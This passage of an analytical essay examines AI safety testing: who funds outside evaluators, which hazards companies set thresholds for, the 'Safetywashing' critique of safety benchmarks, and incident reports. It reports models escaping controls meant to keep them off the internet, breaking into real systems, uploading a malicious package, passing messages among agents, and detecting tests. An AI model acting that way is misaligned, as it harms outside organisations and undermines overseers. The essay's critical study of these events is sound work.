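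Anthropic's risk reports and OpenAI's safety cases are converging on the same kind of measure, a written argument that others can challenge. Like Anthropic, OpenAI left itself room to relax its requirements. Its April 2025 framework allows this if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

### Who pays the testers

Adversarial testing needs funding from outside the AI companies, and philanthropists provide part of it. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for better capability evaluations, including benchmarks for abilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe. The funder names the hazard and researchers propose the test, much as ARPA and its speech researchers did in 1971. This gives the funder clear influence, since academics would probably have built fewer tests of dangerous abilities without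 the money. Open Philanthropy's position is also a little awkward because its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

Governments also fund safety tests. Britain's AI Security Institute runs its own, though it too needs developers to supply models, often with the safeguards switched off.

METR has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Anthropic bars its outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. It also rules out organisations whose revenue and reputation depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, which would still allow one that gets most of its income from them.

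Access matters as much as money, because testers who lose access have nothing to test. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work inside the company. The rules cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. Cooling-off periods are sensible because the field is so small. Of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn, one had helped found Apollo Research and another had led a team at the British institute.

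In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told OpenAI's oversight bodies that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to work openly with outside experts. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of a security incident, and Wang had helped to lead the work on safety cases. They have an obvious grievance, and they acknowledge that several versions of events are circulating. But if staff hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions, a formal right of access will be much less useful. Accounts also differ over OpenAI's preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company had broken up the team in July, and OpenAI's reply that the team remains.

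### Which hazards got tests

Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers fields in which fast progress could upset the balance of power, including energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. The company tests only for AI research, partly because that is "more tractable to assess". Anthropic employs many programmers, whose work leaves records it can count, but it has no comparable evidence about energy.

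AI models have been tested many times for their ability to help make biological weapons, and the main difficulty is interpreting the results. Hacking is easier to score, because a model either breaks into a system or fails to. OpenAI has a threshold for hacking. Anthropic tests for it and withholds some abilities from the public, but none of the four thresholds in version 3.4 of its safety policy concerns hacking as such. The two companies therefore set thresholds for different hazards, even though they sell similar products.

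Laws have also added to the hazards that companies promise to address. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published to show how the company's practices meet new rules in California and the European Union, covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. A legal requirement brought back a hazard that OpenAI had dropped from its own promises, which is strong evidence of outside influence.

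Competition seems to have spread safety tests much less than it spread SWE-bench. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and its highest grade to Anthropic. OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran more kinds of evaluation and worked with more outside testers. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and its reviewers grade partly on what companies publish, so a developer that tests in private would do badly. Even so, it is unsurprising that safety tests have spread less than SWE-bench, because customers ask about programming and seldom about biological weapons.

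### Safety benchmarks and general ability

Researchers and developers also use benchmarks meant to show that a model is safe, such as tests of honesty or of resistance to harmful requests. Scores on these can rise for reasons that have little to do with safety.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied the problem in *Safetywashing*. They took dozens of language models and combined each one's results on ordinary capability benchmarks into a single score, using a statistical method that finds the weighted average on which the models differ most. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings with Spearman's formula:

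correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 on safety. Two models each shift by one place between the rankings, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If the safety ranking were the reverse of the capability ranking, the correlation would be −1.

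Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the correlation was about 0.8. On some other tests, including one of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous. A developer could therefore raise a model's truthfulness score by making the model larger and present the result as an advance in safety.

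When scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with general ability, a higher score is poor evidence that safety work, rather than more computing, caused the improvement. To establish that, a researcher would have to compare models of similar ability. The benchmark still has some value, because a model that knows more may tell fewer falsehoods.

The criticism applies less to tests for dangerous abilities, which are supposed to track capability. The biology questions did so until the models passed nearly all of them and their scores no longer distinguished one model from the next. The criticism is more serious for tests of behaviour. Anthropic warns that models may increasingly detect and manipulate testing, so a stronger model might score better by recognising the test. At least one safety measure has got worse as models improved, which a developer can hardly present as progress. Korbak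 had been working out why OpenAI's Astra-class models had become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

### Results that hurt the developer

The changelogs give some support to the suspicion that developers choose tests they can pass. In May 2025, the month it applied its stricter safeguards, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves those safeguards had to stop. Earlier it had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic explained that the danger came mainly from many users tricking the model, and hardly at all from a few employees stealing it. The explanation is reasonable, but the change allowed the company to meet a standard it had just made easier.

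OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had met its Critical threshold for hacking. In *Path to Astra*, the company judged that the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. It was the first OpenAI model at that level, and the finding required stronger safeguards. Two weeks before, OpenAI had reported early signs in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. A company that wanted an easy pass would have looked less hard. But a Critical rating for hacking may also impress some customers, so the announcement may have done OpenAI less harm than admitting misbehaviour would have.

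The admissions of misbehaviour are better evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. One evaluation partner built all four tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt at concealment.

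Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The scan missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth case, which staff came across in August while preparing material for METR. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs such as public internet addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million, or about 2 per cent, that the scan picked out. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

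The final search was very broad and could have turned up more bad news. Its weak point is the second stage, in which one of the company's models judged the conduct of other models. METR's involvement is a partial check, and preparing for it had already exposed the gap in the first search.

Britain's AI Security Institute had meanwhile reported similar conduct in its own tests, for which it had deliberately switched on internet access. Its testers asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Because the institute also counted the runs in which nothing went wrong, its results are better evidence of how often the model would misbehave than Anthropic's four cases.

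OpenAI's worst incident also began in a hacking test. In July, a research model evaded the controls that kept it off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separate agents had used an internal software service to leave one another messages. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and brought in METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit safety laboratory. Both published their own reports.

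In all of these cases the testers were trying to measure hacking skill, and accidentally learned how the models behave when they can reach real targets. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two habits of the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already found both habits in earlier tests and described them in system cards. Those findings did not trigger safeguards under its policy, because its threshold for misaligned systems concerns sabotage that would make a global catastrophe substantially more likely, and breaking into a few companies' computers falls far short of that.
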